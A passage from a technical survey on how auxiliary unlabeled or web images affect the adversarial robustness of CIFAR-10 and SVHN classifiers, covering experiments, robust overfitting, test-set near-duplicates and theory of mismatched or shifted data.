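| Adversarial training with a margin loss for the attacker | 6.8 points | 48.79% | 55.18% | 6.4 points |

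The stronger attacks lowered the scores of all these networks by 2 to 6 points but hardly changed the gain from the auxiliary images. Ten training runs with the basic method varied by about a quarter of a point in either setting, so a gain of 7.6 points is far more than chance variation would explain. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.85% to 90.93% with adversarial training and from 82.74% to 88.36% with TRADES.

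The last row of the table shows a likely reason for the small gain in Uesato and colleagues. In adversarial training, the attacker usually raises the classifier's ordinary loss, but Uesato and colleagues had it reduce the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Gowal and colleagues found that this choice encourages gradient masking, in which the gradients give an attacker poor directions even though successful perturbations exist. Networks trained this way did as well as the others under 40-step PGD but lost about 6 points under the stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues had also noticed signs of gradient masking on some of the images where MultiTargeted succeeded and PGD failed.

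The TRADES network in their comparison had trained against a different attacker, so its accuracy had less room to fall under MultiTargeted. Uesato and colleagues also trained a labeled-only network against their own margin-based attacker, and it scored 47.10% under MultiTargeted. Training with web images gained 6.25 points over that network, close to the 6.4 points in the last row of the table. Part of this gain may come from a stability term that their method with web images also added to the loss. Still, the 0.77 points seem to reflect mainly the difference between two training recipes.

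### Baselines that overfit

The measured gain from web images is reliable only if the labeled-only baseline is trained well, and such networks are easy to train badly. When Carmon and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10 alone with the settings they used for self-training, it ended with 50.8% robust accuracy because its robust accuracy declined late in training, a problem now called robust overfitting. They reached 54.1% by switching to the training settings of Zhang and colleagues and using early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training.

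The measured gain from the same 500,000 images therefore depends on the baseline. The gain is 11.7 points over the network that overfit, but this figure is misleading because a practitioner who saw robust accuracy falling would stop training sooner. It is 8.4 points over the network with early stopping, which is the same size as the web-image network but was trained with different settings, and 7.1 points over the published TRADES network, which is larger.

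Rice and colleagues put much more emphasis on overfitting in a 2020 study that Gowal and colleagues discuss. They reported that plain adversarial training with early stopping could match TRADES and other newer methods without new images, which implied that some published progress had come from stopping at a better time. Earlier, Uesato and colleagues had improved the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method by about 3 points, also without new images, mainly by using a much shorter training schedule.

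Auxiliary images do more than prevent this late decline. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping, which also avoids the decline, for every network they compared, and the auxiliary images still added about 7.5 points. The networks with auxiliary images also processed about twice as many images during training, counting repeats. However, the labeled-only networks reached their best accuracy before training ended, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap. Unlike Rice and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES was about a point better than plain adversarial training when both used early stopping.

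Better protection against overfitting narrows the gap a little. Gowal and colleagues tried weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights from training as the final network. This keeps accuracy near its peak for longer, so the exact stopping time matters less. Averaging added 1.41 points without auxiliary images and 0.73 points with them, which reduces the images' contribution by about 0.7 points.

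Heavier data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the labeled images, was a poor substitute for new images. Carmon and colleagues tested two popular methods on a labeled-only network that scored 47.5% without them. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, raised the score to 51.2%. AutoAugment, which applies combinations of color changes and distortions, gave 47.4% and did not stop the overfitting. By comparison, the TRADES network reached 55.4% with ordinary augmentation and careful stopping. In the certified experiments, neither method made a noticeable difference, although both are known to improve ordinary classifiers.

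### Larger networks

The record that Uesato and colleagues announced came from a 106-layer network, three times as deep as the 34-layer one in their main comparison. With the web images added, the 34-layer network had low robust accuracy even on its training images, a sign that it was too small to fit them. With the number of web images fixed at 200,000, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack rose from 53.35% at 34 layers to 55.04% at 70 and 56.30% at 106.

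The final figure is 3.72 points above the TRADES network, and 2.95 of those points came with the added layers. Uesato and colleagues report no labeled-only network of the same depth, so we cannot tell from their results how much a deeper network would have gained without web images. The web images are part of the reason a deeper network was needed, since a small network cannot make full use of a much larger training set.

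Gowal and colleagues later filled this gap with a Wide ResNet 70-16, which has 267 million weights, compared with 36 million in the 28-10. They combined it with TRADES, weight averaging and a smoother activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, this network reached 57.20% under AutoAttack. It outscored four earlier methods that had used extra data, including those of Uesato and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues. It also scored 6.4 points above Gowal and colleagues' own basic network, nearly as large a gain as the one from web images.

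The auxiliary images helped this larger network at least as much as the small one. Adding 500,000 of them raised its robust accuracy by 8.7 points, to 65.88%. Gowal and colleagues used a different schedule of training steps in the two cases, so a small part of the gain may come from the schedule. But the result shows that web images do more than make up for a network that is too small or badly trained.

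Two other tests used the same settings. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations of size 128/255, they raised it from 74.50% to 80.53%. These gains of 6.9 and 6.0 points are close to those for the original task.

### Copies of the test images

Tiny Images contains CIFAR-10, including its test images, so a careless selection could put those images or near-duplicates of them into the auxiliary set. Even without the true labels, the labeler would usually classify them correctly, and the network would learn to keep its predictions stable around the same images later used to test it against attacks. The measured gain would then partly reflect memorization of the test set.

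Removing exact copies of test images from web data is not enough, because the web holds many resized, cropped or recompressed versions of popular pictures. Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates in the first version of their study. For the final version, they compared images by GIST descriptors, which summarize the overall layout of a scene, and removed about a million that were too close to a test image. Robust accuracies in the first version had been 0.5 to 2 points higher across all experiments. The upper end of that range exceeds the 0.77-point gain over TRADES that they reported under the MultiTargeted attack.

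Carmon and colleagues compared pixel values directly and removed every image that differed from some test image by less than a set limit, typically about 36 steps out of 255 per pixel value. This limit is loose enough to catch many pictures that are not copies, and it removed about 13.5 million of the 79.3 million images in the collection. They then inspected pairs just beyond the limit and confirmed that the pictures were substantially different. Because Gowal and colleagues reused this cleaned set in their main comparison, near-duplicates are unlikely to explain the gain of about 7.5 points.

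## How does the gain fall as the images become less like the target?

In each experiment with web images, the source of the pool fixed its mismatch with the target, so none of them shows how the gain changes as the mismatch grows. Measuring that requires varying the mismatch while holding the rest of the training fixed. Carmon and colleagues varied the share of irrelevant images, Uesato and colleagues compared curated with uncurated pictures, and Deng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to images of house numbers. In all three cases the gain shrank as the mismatch grew, but moderately mismatched images were still much better than none. The theory of irrelevant images predicts that they greatly increase the number of unlabeled images needed, though a large enough pool can make up for them.

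### The price of irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues extended their Gaussian model by splitting the ñ unlabeled examples into two groups. A fraction α is relevant and follows the target distribution, and the rest are pure noise centered at zero. Self-training pseudo-labels and averages all the examples without separating the two groups. The final weights equal αγμ plus the average of ỹz over the whole pool, where z is the noise in an example and ỹ is its pseudo-label.

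As before, γ equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong pseudo-labels, now counted only among the relevant examples. An irrelevant example has no class center, so it adds nothing to the first term, but it adds as much noise to the second term as any other example. The signal therefore shrinks to a fraction α of its former length, while the noise in each weight stays at about σ/√ñ. To restore the old signal-to-noise ratio, √ñ must grow by a factor of 1/α, so the pool must grow by a factor of 1/α².

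Their theorem makes this precise. With n₀ labeled examples and a large enough dimension d, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% once

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; n_0\cdot\frac{288\,\epsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}} .$$

At α = 1, this is the guarantee for a fully relevant pool. The required dimension also rises as α falls, because the proof requires α²√(d/n₀) to exceed a constant. The table shows the effect of the factor 1/α² for a few values of α.

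| Relevant fraction α | Pool needed, relative to a fully relevant one | Relevant images in that pool | Fully relevant images that 500,000 mixed ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 320,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 125,000 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 20,000 |

The third column shows that irrelevant images add noise as well as taking up space. A pool that is half irrelevant must be four times as large to match a fully relevant one. Doubling it would restore the number of relevant images, but they must also outweigh the noise from the others. A perfect filter would halve the required pool size. Applied to 500,000 images of which half are relevant, it would leave 250,000 relevant images, which are worth twice as much in this model as the unfiltered pool.

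The formula also makes the effects of irrelevant images and wrong pseudo-labels comparable, since the signal depends only on the product αγ. A relevant image with a wrong label reduces the signal, while an irrelevant image does not change it. A pool that is half irrelevant, with the other half correctly labeled, therefore gives the same signal as a fully relevant pool in which a quarter of the labels are wrong.

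A sharper proof could not remove the factor 1/α² for this form of self-training. Carmon and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for the case in which every coordinate of μ equals 1. If the pool is smaller than a certain constant times n₀(ε²/α²)√(d/n₀), the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to chance when d is large. That constant is smaller than the 288 in the sufficient pool size, so neither result covers the sizes in between, but both thresholds scale with 1/α². The lower bound covers only the procedure that averages over the whole pool, and would not apply to a method that could recognize and drop irrelevant examples.

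The theorem also shows that, for any fixed α above zero, a large enough pool still gives a robust classifier. If a pool is four times the minimum size required when every image is relevant, half of its images can be irrelevant and the guarantee still holds. The amount of mismatch the theorem allows therefore depends on how far the pool's size exceeds that minimum, which nobody knows for photographs.

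At α = 0 the signal vanishes, but the final weights still depend on the intermediate classifier. The pseudo-label of a noise example is the sign of that classifier's score, so the average of ỹx̃ over very many noise examples points along the intermediate classifier's weights. The new classifier therefore becomes a copy of the intermediate one, which is fairly accurate in this model but not robust.

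### Irrelevant images with a signal of their own

Modeling the irrelevant images as pure noise is convenient but optimistic, because real photographs that show none of the target classes still have structure. A classifier trained to recognize ten classes must also assign each of these photographs to one of them. Carmon and colleagues remark that their conclusions would still hold if the irrelevant examples clustered around some other center μ₂, provided that μ₂ is nearly perpendicular to μ, as a randomly drawn center would be in high dimensions. Their remark does not cover the case where μ₂ points partly in the same direction as μ.

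In that case the labeler tends to give most of the irrelevant examples the same label. Let κ be the average pseudo-label among them, which is 0 if the labels split evenly and 1 if they are all +1. As the pool grows, the noise averages away and the weights approach

$$\alpha\gamma\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\kappa\,\mu_2 .$$

The second term does not shrink with more images. If many of the pictures pseudo-labeled "frog" show wet leaves, for example, adding more such pictures would strengthen the model's association between leaves and frogs.

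How much does such a tilt matter? For a linear classifier with weights w, Carmon and colleagues give the exact robust error:

$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}} = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Let φ be the angle between w and μ. The fraction inside Q is then at least (√d/σ)(cos φ − ε). Because √d/σ is large in this model, the error is close to zero whenever cos φ is clearly above ε. For attacks with ε up to one half, any angle clearly below 60° is safe.

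Suppose μ₂ is as long as μ and lies 80° away from it, and the labeler is so good that γ and κ are both close to 1. If half the pool is irrelevant, the final weights end up about 40° from μ, and the classifier remains robust to every attack with ε up to one half. If 80% of the pool is irrelevant, the angle is about 67°, and an attack with ε a little above 0.4 can succeed when the weights are of similar size. If the irrelevant images added only noise, a pool 25 times larger would compensate in the second case. But a larger pool does not correct for a misleading signal, because the angle depends on the proportion of irrelevant images and not on the total number. Deng and colleagues proved that, in an extreme case, a badly shifted pool leaves self-training with an error of about one half.

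Theory therefore suggests that images without a signal cause a gradual, recoverable loss of gain, while images with a misleading signal limit how large the gain can be. Web pools probably contain both kinds.

### Random photographs mixed into the pool

To test the prediction on photographs, Carmon and colleagues drew 500,000 images at random from the cleaned Tiny Images collection, few of which show any of the ten classes. They mixed these with their main auxiliary set to make several pools of 500,000 images, each with a different fraction of relevant images. They ran the same robust self-training on every pool, once with adversarial training and once with stability training, which replaces the attack with random noise and leads to certified accuracy.

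They used a Wide ResNet 40-2 to save computation, a network a fifth as wide as the 28-10 in their main experiments. Trained on the labeled images alone, it reached 81.3% standard accuracy and 52.1% robust accuracy under their tuned PGD attack at ε = 8/255. They trained this baseline with the published TRADES settings and it did not overfit, so a badly trained baseline does not explain the gains they measured.

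The gain rose almost steadily with the fraction of relevant images. When about 80% of the images were relevant, the results were already close to those of the full auxiliary set, and at 50%, adversarial training and stability training both still gave a noticeable improvement over the baseline. Adversarial training never fell below the baseline, though its gain was negligible when none of the images were relevant. Stability training did worse than the baseline when 0% or 20% of the images were relevant.

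The theory fits the upper half of this range fairly well. By the 1/α² rule, 500,000 images of which 80% are relevant are worth 320,000 relevant ones, and 500,000 of which half are relevant are worth 125,000. In a separate experiment with the larger network, Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 auxiliary images brought roughly half the gain of 500,000. Together, these figures imply a small loss at 80% and a loss of somewhat less than half the gain at 50%, which is compatible with what they saw. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different networks and the Gaussian model doesn't predict accuracy in percentage points.

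The results at the lower end need another explanation. In the theorem, the final weights come from the auxiliary pool alone, so a useless pool gives a useless classifier. In the experiment, labeled CIFAR-10 images filled half of every training batch whatever the pool contained, which probably kept the adversarially trained network from losing robustness. A recipe that weighted all 550,000 images equally might have done worse at 0%.

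Carmon and colleagues do not explain why stability training is more sensitive. One possibility is that certification requires the network to classify a large majority of very noisy copies of an image correctly, which is hard for a small network, and images of unrelated things use up part of its capacity. If so, the harm at 20% would be smaller for a wider network, but Carmon and colleagues did not test one.

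Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90% to 95% of the pool they treated as fully relevant was actually relevant. The point marked 80% therefore had a true relevance of about 72% to 76%, and the point marked 50% had about 45% to 48%. This correction moves every point to the left by the same factor, so it does not change the shape of the curve. But the experiment did not measure the gain from a perfectly clean pool, which might be a little higher than the highest gain they report.

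The result at 0% also suggests that stability can't be learned from just any image. The network learned to keep its predictions stable around half a million random photographs, but this barely improved its stability around CIFAR-10 test images. In this experiment at least, robustness came from images that resembled the target.

### Curated against uncurated images

Irrelevant pictures are only one source of mismatch, because the people who labeled CIFAR-10 also rejected some pictures that showed the right class. Uesato and colleagues point out that the labeling instructions excluded line drawings and required that only one instance of the object be present. A search for horses would accept a picture of a cartoon horse, or of four horses, that the CIFAR-10 labelers would have rejected.

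To measure the effect of such differences, they repeated their experiment with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and up to 32,000 unlabeled ones, but drew the unlabeled images from a set of 200,000 tiny images selected by keyword and by a classifier's confidence. The number of images, the training method and the attack stayed the same, so the source of the unlabeled images was nearly the only difference between the two experiments.

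| Training images | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|
| 4,000 labeled, with TRADES | about 32.4% |
| 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled tiny images | 48.6% |
| 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images | 54.1% |

The tiny images added 16.2 points, about three quarters of the 21.7 points that the CIFAR-10 images added. Uesato and colleagues conclude that extra images from the same distribution are significantly better than mismatched ones, but that mismatched images are still much better than none.

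The 5.5-point gap in the table is probably more reliable than the 16.2-point gain. The gain comes from comparing two training methods under a fairly weak attack. In a comparison of that kind, their method later lost most of its lead over TRADES when they switched to the MultiTargeted attack. A stronger attack is unlikely to erase a gain this large, but the gain may well be smaller than 16.2 points. The 5.5-point gap separates two networks trained with the same method, so any overestimate from the weak attack should be similar for both.

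The gap may be too small because the classifier that picked the tiny images was trained on CIFAR-10, apparently with many more than 4,000 labels. This made the pool cleaner than a practitioner with only 4,000 labels could have made it. But part of the 5.5-point gap may come from wrong labels rather than from the images themselves, because the labeler that supplied the fixed pseudo-labels was trained on only the 4,000 labeled images and was likely to make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. A better labeler would recover that part without any change to the pool.

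### House numbers under increasing noise

Web images differ from CIFAR-10 in ways that are hard to measure. Deng and colleagues chose a mismatch they could control. They added random Gaussian noise at four levels to the extra images of SVHN and used each noisy version as the auxiliary set for a Wide ResNet 16-8 trained on the 73,000 core images. They tested with a PGD attack at ε = 4/255 on images without added Gaussian noise.

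The mismatch was very small at the start. An ordinary classifier trained on the core set correctly classified 96.8% of the test images and 98.4% of the extra images. In experiments by Carmon and colleagues with the same network design and perturbation size, extra images from the same source, without added noise, had raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points.

Adding more noise to the extra images reduced the gain in robust accuracy over the labeled-only network, but there was still a gain up to a standard deviation of 0.1. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise at that level typically shifts each value by about 25 of the 255 steps, while the attacker could shift each value by at most 4. At least for this kind of change, then, the extra images helped even when their pixels were typically shifted several times further than the attacker could shift them.

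A typical noisy image is therefore outside the region that the attacker can reach from the original, yet training on it still helped. This may be partly because random noise leaves the digit legible. A labeler can often still recognize a noisy 7, and the stability that the network learns around it involves the same strokes that matter in a clean 7. Noise is also an unusual mismatch because stability training deliberately adds it to make networks more stable. The noise may therefore have both helped and hurt, and an equally large change in lighting or typeface could be worse.

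As the noise grows, the images look less like the test images, and the pseudo-labels become less accurate because the labeler was trained on clean digits. Deng and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the true labels, although SVHN includes them. Their curve therefore shows the combined effect, which is what a practitioner would see, but not the separate effect of the change in the images.

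*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier evidence that transformations that preserve the meaning of images can drastically alter a network's robustness, even when the network is trained anew on the transformed images. Robust accuracy can depend on image properties that hardly affect ordinary recognition, so it would be wrong to conclude from this test that every change that preserves content is mild.

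### When extra images first help and then hurt

The experiments so far fixed the amount of auxiliary data and varied its quality, but practitioners more often have a source of fixed quality and must decide how much of it to use. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found that a small amount of shifted data can lower the error while a large amount of the same data raises it above its level with no shifted data. They measured standard accuracy, with no attacker, and their shifted samples had labels.

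Their simplest example can be worked by hand. Each "image" is a single number. The two target classes are normal distributions centered at −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of σ = 10, and the best classifier puts its threshold at 0. In the shifted data, both centers lie further right by Δ. The learner has n target samples and m shifted ones, does not know which are which, and places the threshold halfway between the two class averages. The expected squared error of that threshold is

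$$\left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, the systematic pull of the shifted samples toward the wrong threshold. The second is the variance, the random error from having few samples. With n = 100 and Δ = 1.6, the two terms change as follows.

| Shifted samples m | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
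| 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.09 | 2.21 |

De Silva and colleagues report that the classification error is lowest at 28 shifted samples, the second row of the table. The first few shifted samples always help in this model, because the variance falls at once while the squared bias is still tiny. With an unlimited supply of shifted samples, their sum approaches Δ², which exceeds the starting value σ²/n when Δ is larger than σ/√n. Here σ/√n is 1, so when Δ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of shifted data gives a lower error than the 100 target samples alone.

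The same pattern appeared in small neural networks trained on photographs. In one test, the target task was to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10, and the extra data were pictures of the same two classes rotated by a fixed angle. Adding more slightly rotated pictures steadily lowered the error. At 60° and 135°, a pool 20 times the size of the target set gave a higher error than a smaller pool did. Likewise, lightly blurred pictures of frogs and horses always helped, while heavily blurred ones helped only in small numbers. De Silva and colleagues also found this pattern when the extra data came from other classes, and when they added sketches to a small set of photographs.

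One of their experiments is closer to the use of web images and showed no such reversal. The target was CIFAR-10, and the extra data were ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to the same size, from the CINIC-10 collection. Adding more ImageNet pictures kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 pictures would have. This agrees with the comparison by Uesato and colleagues, in which mismatched photographs gave most of the gain of matched ones. Ordinary photographs of the right objects appear to be similar enough to the target to stay within the limit.

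The reversal became weaker or disappeared when the target set was large. With plenty of target data, the variance is already low and the shifted samples add mostly bias, so the error may rise from the start. But De Silva and colleagues also argue that how much target data this takes depends on the difficulty of the task. In a noisier version of their example, the error still fell and then rose with 500 target samples.

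Robust classification is a harder task in this sense, and the 50,000 labeled images of CIFAR-10 are far from enough for it. By the reasoning above, the variance is still large when the goal is robustness, so shifted images should remain useful even when the shift is large enough, and the images numerous enough, to harm an ordinary classifier. This is an inference from a model without an attacker, and nobody has tested it directly. One result suggests that adding images can start to hurt robust training too. When Uesato and colleagues enlarged their pool of tiny images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy under the 20-step attack fell from 62.18% to 58.04%, which they attribute to a larger share of out-of-distribution images.

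That drop also differs from the model in that the larger pool was of lower quality. Uesato and colleagues filled it by going further down a ranking of images by confidence, so the mismatch grew with the pool. In the experiments of De Silva and colleagues, every additional sample came from the same shifted distribution. A practitioner who keeps taking images from a ranked list faces both an accumulating bias and a shrinking fraction of relevant images.

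### Weighting the labeled images

As a remedy, De Silva and colleagues propose giving the target samples more weight in the training loss. If the shifted samples are known, the learner can average the loss separately over the target and shifted samples, then weight the two averages. With the best weight, the error in their simple example never rose above that of a learner without shifted data, whatever the size of the shift or the number of shifted samples. In their neural networks, the best weight on the target samples came close to 1 when there were many shifted samples but never reached it, so even very different data received a little weight.

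They regard this as a proof of concept because its two requirements are hard to meet with most datasets. The learner must know which samples are shifted and must have a separate set of target samples for tuning the weight. When the learner didn't know which samples were shifted, neither data augmentation nor pre-training on ImageNet stopped the error from rising as more pictures of ships and trucks were added to 100 target pictures of birds and cats.

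Robust training with auxiliary images meets both requirements. The labeled images come from the target distribution and everything else is auxiliary, so no detection is needed, and some of the labeled images can be used for tuning. The weight w in robust self-training works the same way. De Silva and colleagues also found that filling half or three quarters of each batch with target samples helped, since a large auxiliary pool otherwise leaves too few of them in each batch.

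Weighting can limit the harm from a poor pool, but a weight close to 1 on the labeled images returns training to the labeled-only baseline, with robust accuracy of about 50%. All the gains discussed here required the network to learn a good deal from the auxiliary images. Ghosh and colleagues observe that methods of this kind need a considerable amount of additional unlabeled data, which often comes from a similar but slightly different distribution. In the Gaussian model these two observations are connected, because less relevant images are needed in larger numbers to reach the same robustness.

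## What does theory say when all the images come from a shifted domain?

The theorem on irrelevant images assumes that a fraction α of the pool follows the target distribution exactly. A collection such as Cheap-10 may contain no such images, since a search engine's pictures of trucks can all differ slightly from the trucks in CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues analyzed this case in a two-class model where every auxiliary image belongs to one of the target classes, but the centers of both classes may have moved. They proved that self-training still gives a robust classifier if the centers have moved by less than a fixed fraction of the distance between them. For larger movements, they state that it can fail completely. Their claim that shifted images can be better than images from the target distribution holds only in a narrow sense.

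### Class centers in feature space

Schmidt and colleagues modeled an image as a class center plus noise. Deng and colleagues generalize this by adding a function ρ. They draw a list of numbers z from the normal distribution N(μ, σ²I), multiply it by the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and apply ρ to get the image x = ρ(yz). If ρ returns its input unchanged, this is Schmidt and colleagues' model. If ρ is a neural network, the model covers common image generators, which also turn random numbers into images.

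The classifiers in the model have the form

$$f(x)=\text{sgn}\big(w\cdot(\vartheta(x)-b)\big).$$

Here ϑ turns an image into a list of d features, w gives each feature a weight, and b is a point on the decision boundary. Training sets w and b but keeps ϑ fixed. The classifier is therefore still linear, but in the features instead of the pixel values, and the class centers are averages of features. Deng and colleagues assume that neither ρ nor ϑ can magnify a change in its input by more than a constant factor. Otherwise, an attacker could turn a tiny change in the pixels into a huge change in the features.

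Training starts with 2n labeled images. The average of yϑ(x) over half of them gives the first weights, and the plain average of ϑ(x) over the other half gives the first b. This classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the auxiliary images. If m₊ and m₋ are the average features of the images it labels +1 and −1, the final classifier has

$$\tilde w=\tfrac12\,(m_+-m_-),\qquad \tilde b=\tfrac12\,(m_++m_-).$$

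The final classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. Because each group is averaged separately, having twice as many images of one class does not move the midpoint. The labeled images affect this classifier only through the pseudo-labels. Deng and colleagues left the labeled images out of the final averages to simplify the analysis, and found that training on both sets together worked better in practice.

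For robust learning from labeled images alone, they recover Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound of about ε²√d/log d labels. They also state that n = 1 is enough for a standard error of 1%. This cannot be right for their method as described, because with n = 1 the point b is a single image, which lies near one class center instead of between the two. The classifier then guesses at random on images from that class and gets about a quarter of all images wrong. A larger fixed number of labels, with both classes well represented, avoids the problem, and the theorem on shifted images allows for this.

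### How far the centers may move

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two target class centers in feature space, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ the auxiliary ones. Deng and colleagues measure the mismatch by the mean-shift ratio

$$d_\nu=\frac{\max\big(\|\mu_1-\tilde\mu_1\|,\ \|\mu_2-\tilde\mu_2\|\big)}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}.$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the center that moved further moved a tenth of the distance between the two auxiliary centers. The ratio is small whenever the auxiliary and target distributions of each class are close in Wasserstein distance.

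Their main theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 1% if d_ν is below some constant c₀, which is itself no larger than 1/4. The dimension d must be large enough, the number of labeled images must exceed a constant that depends on neither d nor ε, and the number of auxiliary images must satisfy

$$\tilde n \;\gtrsim\; \epsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d,$$

where ≳ means "at least a constant times". Apart from logarithms, this is the number of labeled target images that robust learning would need without a pool. Shifted, unlabeled images can therefore replace matched, labeled ones at roughly the same rate. The logarithms are not negligible, however. The sufficient number of shifted images exceeds the necessary number of labeled ones by a factor of (log d)², which is about 85 at d = 10,000, and the theorem leaves the constants unspecified.

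The theorem also places four conditions on the auxiliary images.

- Neither class may be vanishingly rare in the pool, because each group needs enough images for a reliable average.
- The two auxiliary centers must lie at a distance of order √d from each other. The appendix adds that the constant in front of √d must be large enough. An attacker who changes every feature by ε can move an image toward the boundary by up to ε√d, so centers closer together than that would leave no room for a robust boundary.
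- The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations from the center are no more common than under a normal distribution. Its size in any direction may grow no faster than d^(1/4).
- An image's position along one direction must not reveal much about its noise in the others. Pseudo-labeling sorts images by their position along a single direction. If the noise in many other directions varied along with it, the sorting would bias both averages, and more images would not remove the bias.

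The third condition can be relaxed, but more images are then needed. Deng and colleagues extend the theorem to noise with heavier tails, where the required number of images depends on how quickly the tails fall. If the chance of a deviation of t times the noise level falls only as 1/t⁴, their formula gives on the order of ε²d√(log d) images. At d = 10,000, that is about 33 times as many as for sub-Gaussian noise, if the constants are the same.

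The proof relies twice on the ratio d_ν being small. A small ratio keeps the auxiliary centers on the correct side of the first classifier's boundary, so that at least 90% of the pseudo-labels are right on average, and it keeps the target centers on the correct side of the final boundary. If the auxiliary centers are 2D apart, each lies at a distance D from the final boundary. A target center can be closer to the boundary than its auxiliary counterpart by at most 2d_νD, which leaves a distance of at least (1 − 2d_ν)D. This distance has to cover both the attack and the errors in w̃ and b̃. It is at least D/2 when d_ν = 1/4, but may be zero when d_ν = 1/2.

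### A worked example

In an example with d = 10,000 features, which are the raw input values, the target centers are μ = (1, …, 1) and −μ, the noise is σ = 10, and the attack has size ε = 0.5. Both auxiliary centers move by the same vector v, so they remain 200 apart and d_ν = ‖v‖/200. If the pool is very large and every pseudo-label is correct, the final weights equal μ for any v and the boundary passes through v, so the shift changes only the threshold.

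Let v = t(1, …, 1), so that d_ν = t/2. The classifier's decision depends only on an image's score, which is the sum of its values divided by 100. The target centers have scores of 100 and −100, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker can change it by at most 50. The learned threshold is at 100t instead of 0. An image of the positive class is safe if its score exceeds the threshold by more than 50, so the robust error of that class is Q(5 − 10t), where Q is the normal tail probability defined earlier. The threshold moves away from the negative class as t grows, so that class has almost no errors, and the overall error is about half that of the positive class.

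| Shift t | Mean-shift ratio d_ν | Learned threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 80 | 1.1% | 49.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 100 | 25.0% | 50.0% |

At v = (1, …, 1), the learned threshold falls exactly on the positive target center. Without an attack, the classifier gets half of the positive images wrong. Under attack, it gets essentially all the positive images wrong and all the negative images right, so the robust error is one half.

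At a ratio of 0.25, standard error is still practically zero, although an attacker can already fool the classifier on a quarter of all images. A practitioner who checked only standard accuracy would conclude that the shifted images were harmless.

The row for 0.25 also shows why the theorem guarantees only *some* constant no larger than 1/4. At that ratio, the positive center is 50 from the threshold, exactly the distance the attack can cover. Raising d to a million, with σ growing as d^(1/4), would leave the robust error at 25% for that ratio but bring it close to zero for any smaller one. With a stronger attack, the safe ratio would be lower than 1/4.

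The direction of the shift matters as much as its length. Suppose instead that v = (1, −1, 1, −1, …), which has the same length as (1, …, 1) and so also gives a ratio of 1/2. Its values sum to zero, so the threshold stays at 0 and the robust error is again practically zero. Similarly, if the auxiliary photographs were all a little brighter than the target ones, the shift would do no harm unless brightness helped to distinguish the classes. The mean-shift ratio does not capture the effect of direction because it depends only on distances.

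A few labeled images would be enough to correct for even the harmful version of this shift. The auxiliary images supply the correct weights, so only the threshold, a single number, remains to be estimated. Ten labeled images per class locate the midpoint between the target centers to within about 2 points of score, on a scale where the centers are 200 apart. The procedure Deng and colleagues analyze does not use the labels this way. Mixing labeled images into the final averages, as the experiments do, gives part of the benefit. With half of the weight on plentiful labeled images, the threshold in the last row would be 50 instead of 100, and the robust error would be 25% instead of 50%.

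### What wrong pseudo-labels change

The table assumes correct pseudo-labels, which is realistic for small shifts. A good first classifier has a threshold near 0. At t = 0.5, the auxiliary centers have scores of 150 and −50, so even the nearer center is five standard deviations from the threshold, and almost every image receives the correct label.

At t = 1, the negative auxiliary center has a score of 0, which is the first classifier's threshold, so the classifier labels half of the negative auxiliary images +1. These make up a third of the images labeled +1 and lower that group's average score from 200 to about 136. The images still labeled −1 average about −8. The new threshold is the midpoint of the two averages, 64, instead of the 100 that correct labels would give. This lowers the standard error from 25% to less than 0.01% and the robust error from 50% to 46%.

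The wrong labels help here because the first classifier learned its threshold from target images, so using that threshold to label the shifted images moves the final threshold back toward the right place. This is far from enough to make the classifier robust, and it depends on the auxiliary images falling on both sides of the first threshold.

### Shifts of one half or more

Deng and colleagues state that, with high probability, self-training has a robust error of at least 49% under the worst auxiliary distribution with a ratio d_ν of 1/2 or more. Not every such distribution is harmful, and the alternating shift above is one that is not.

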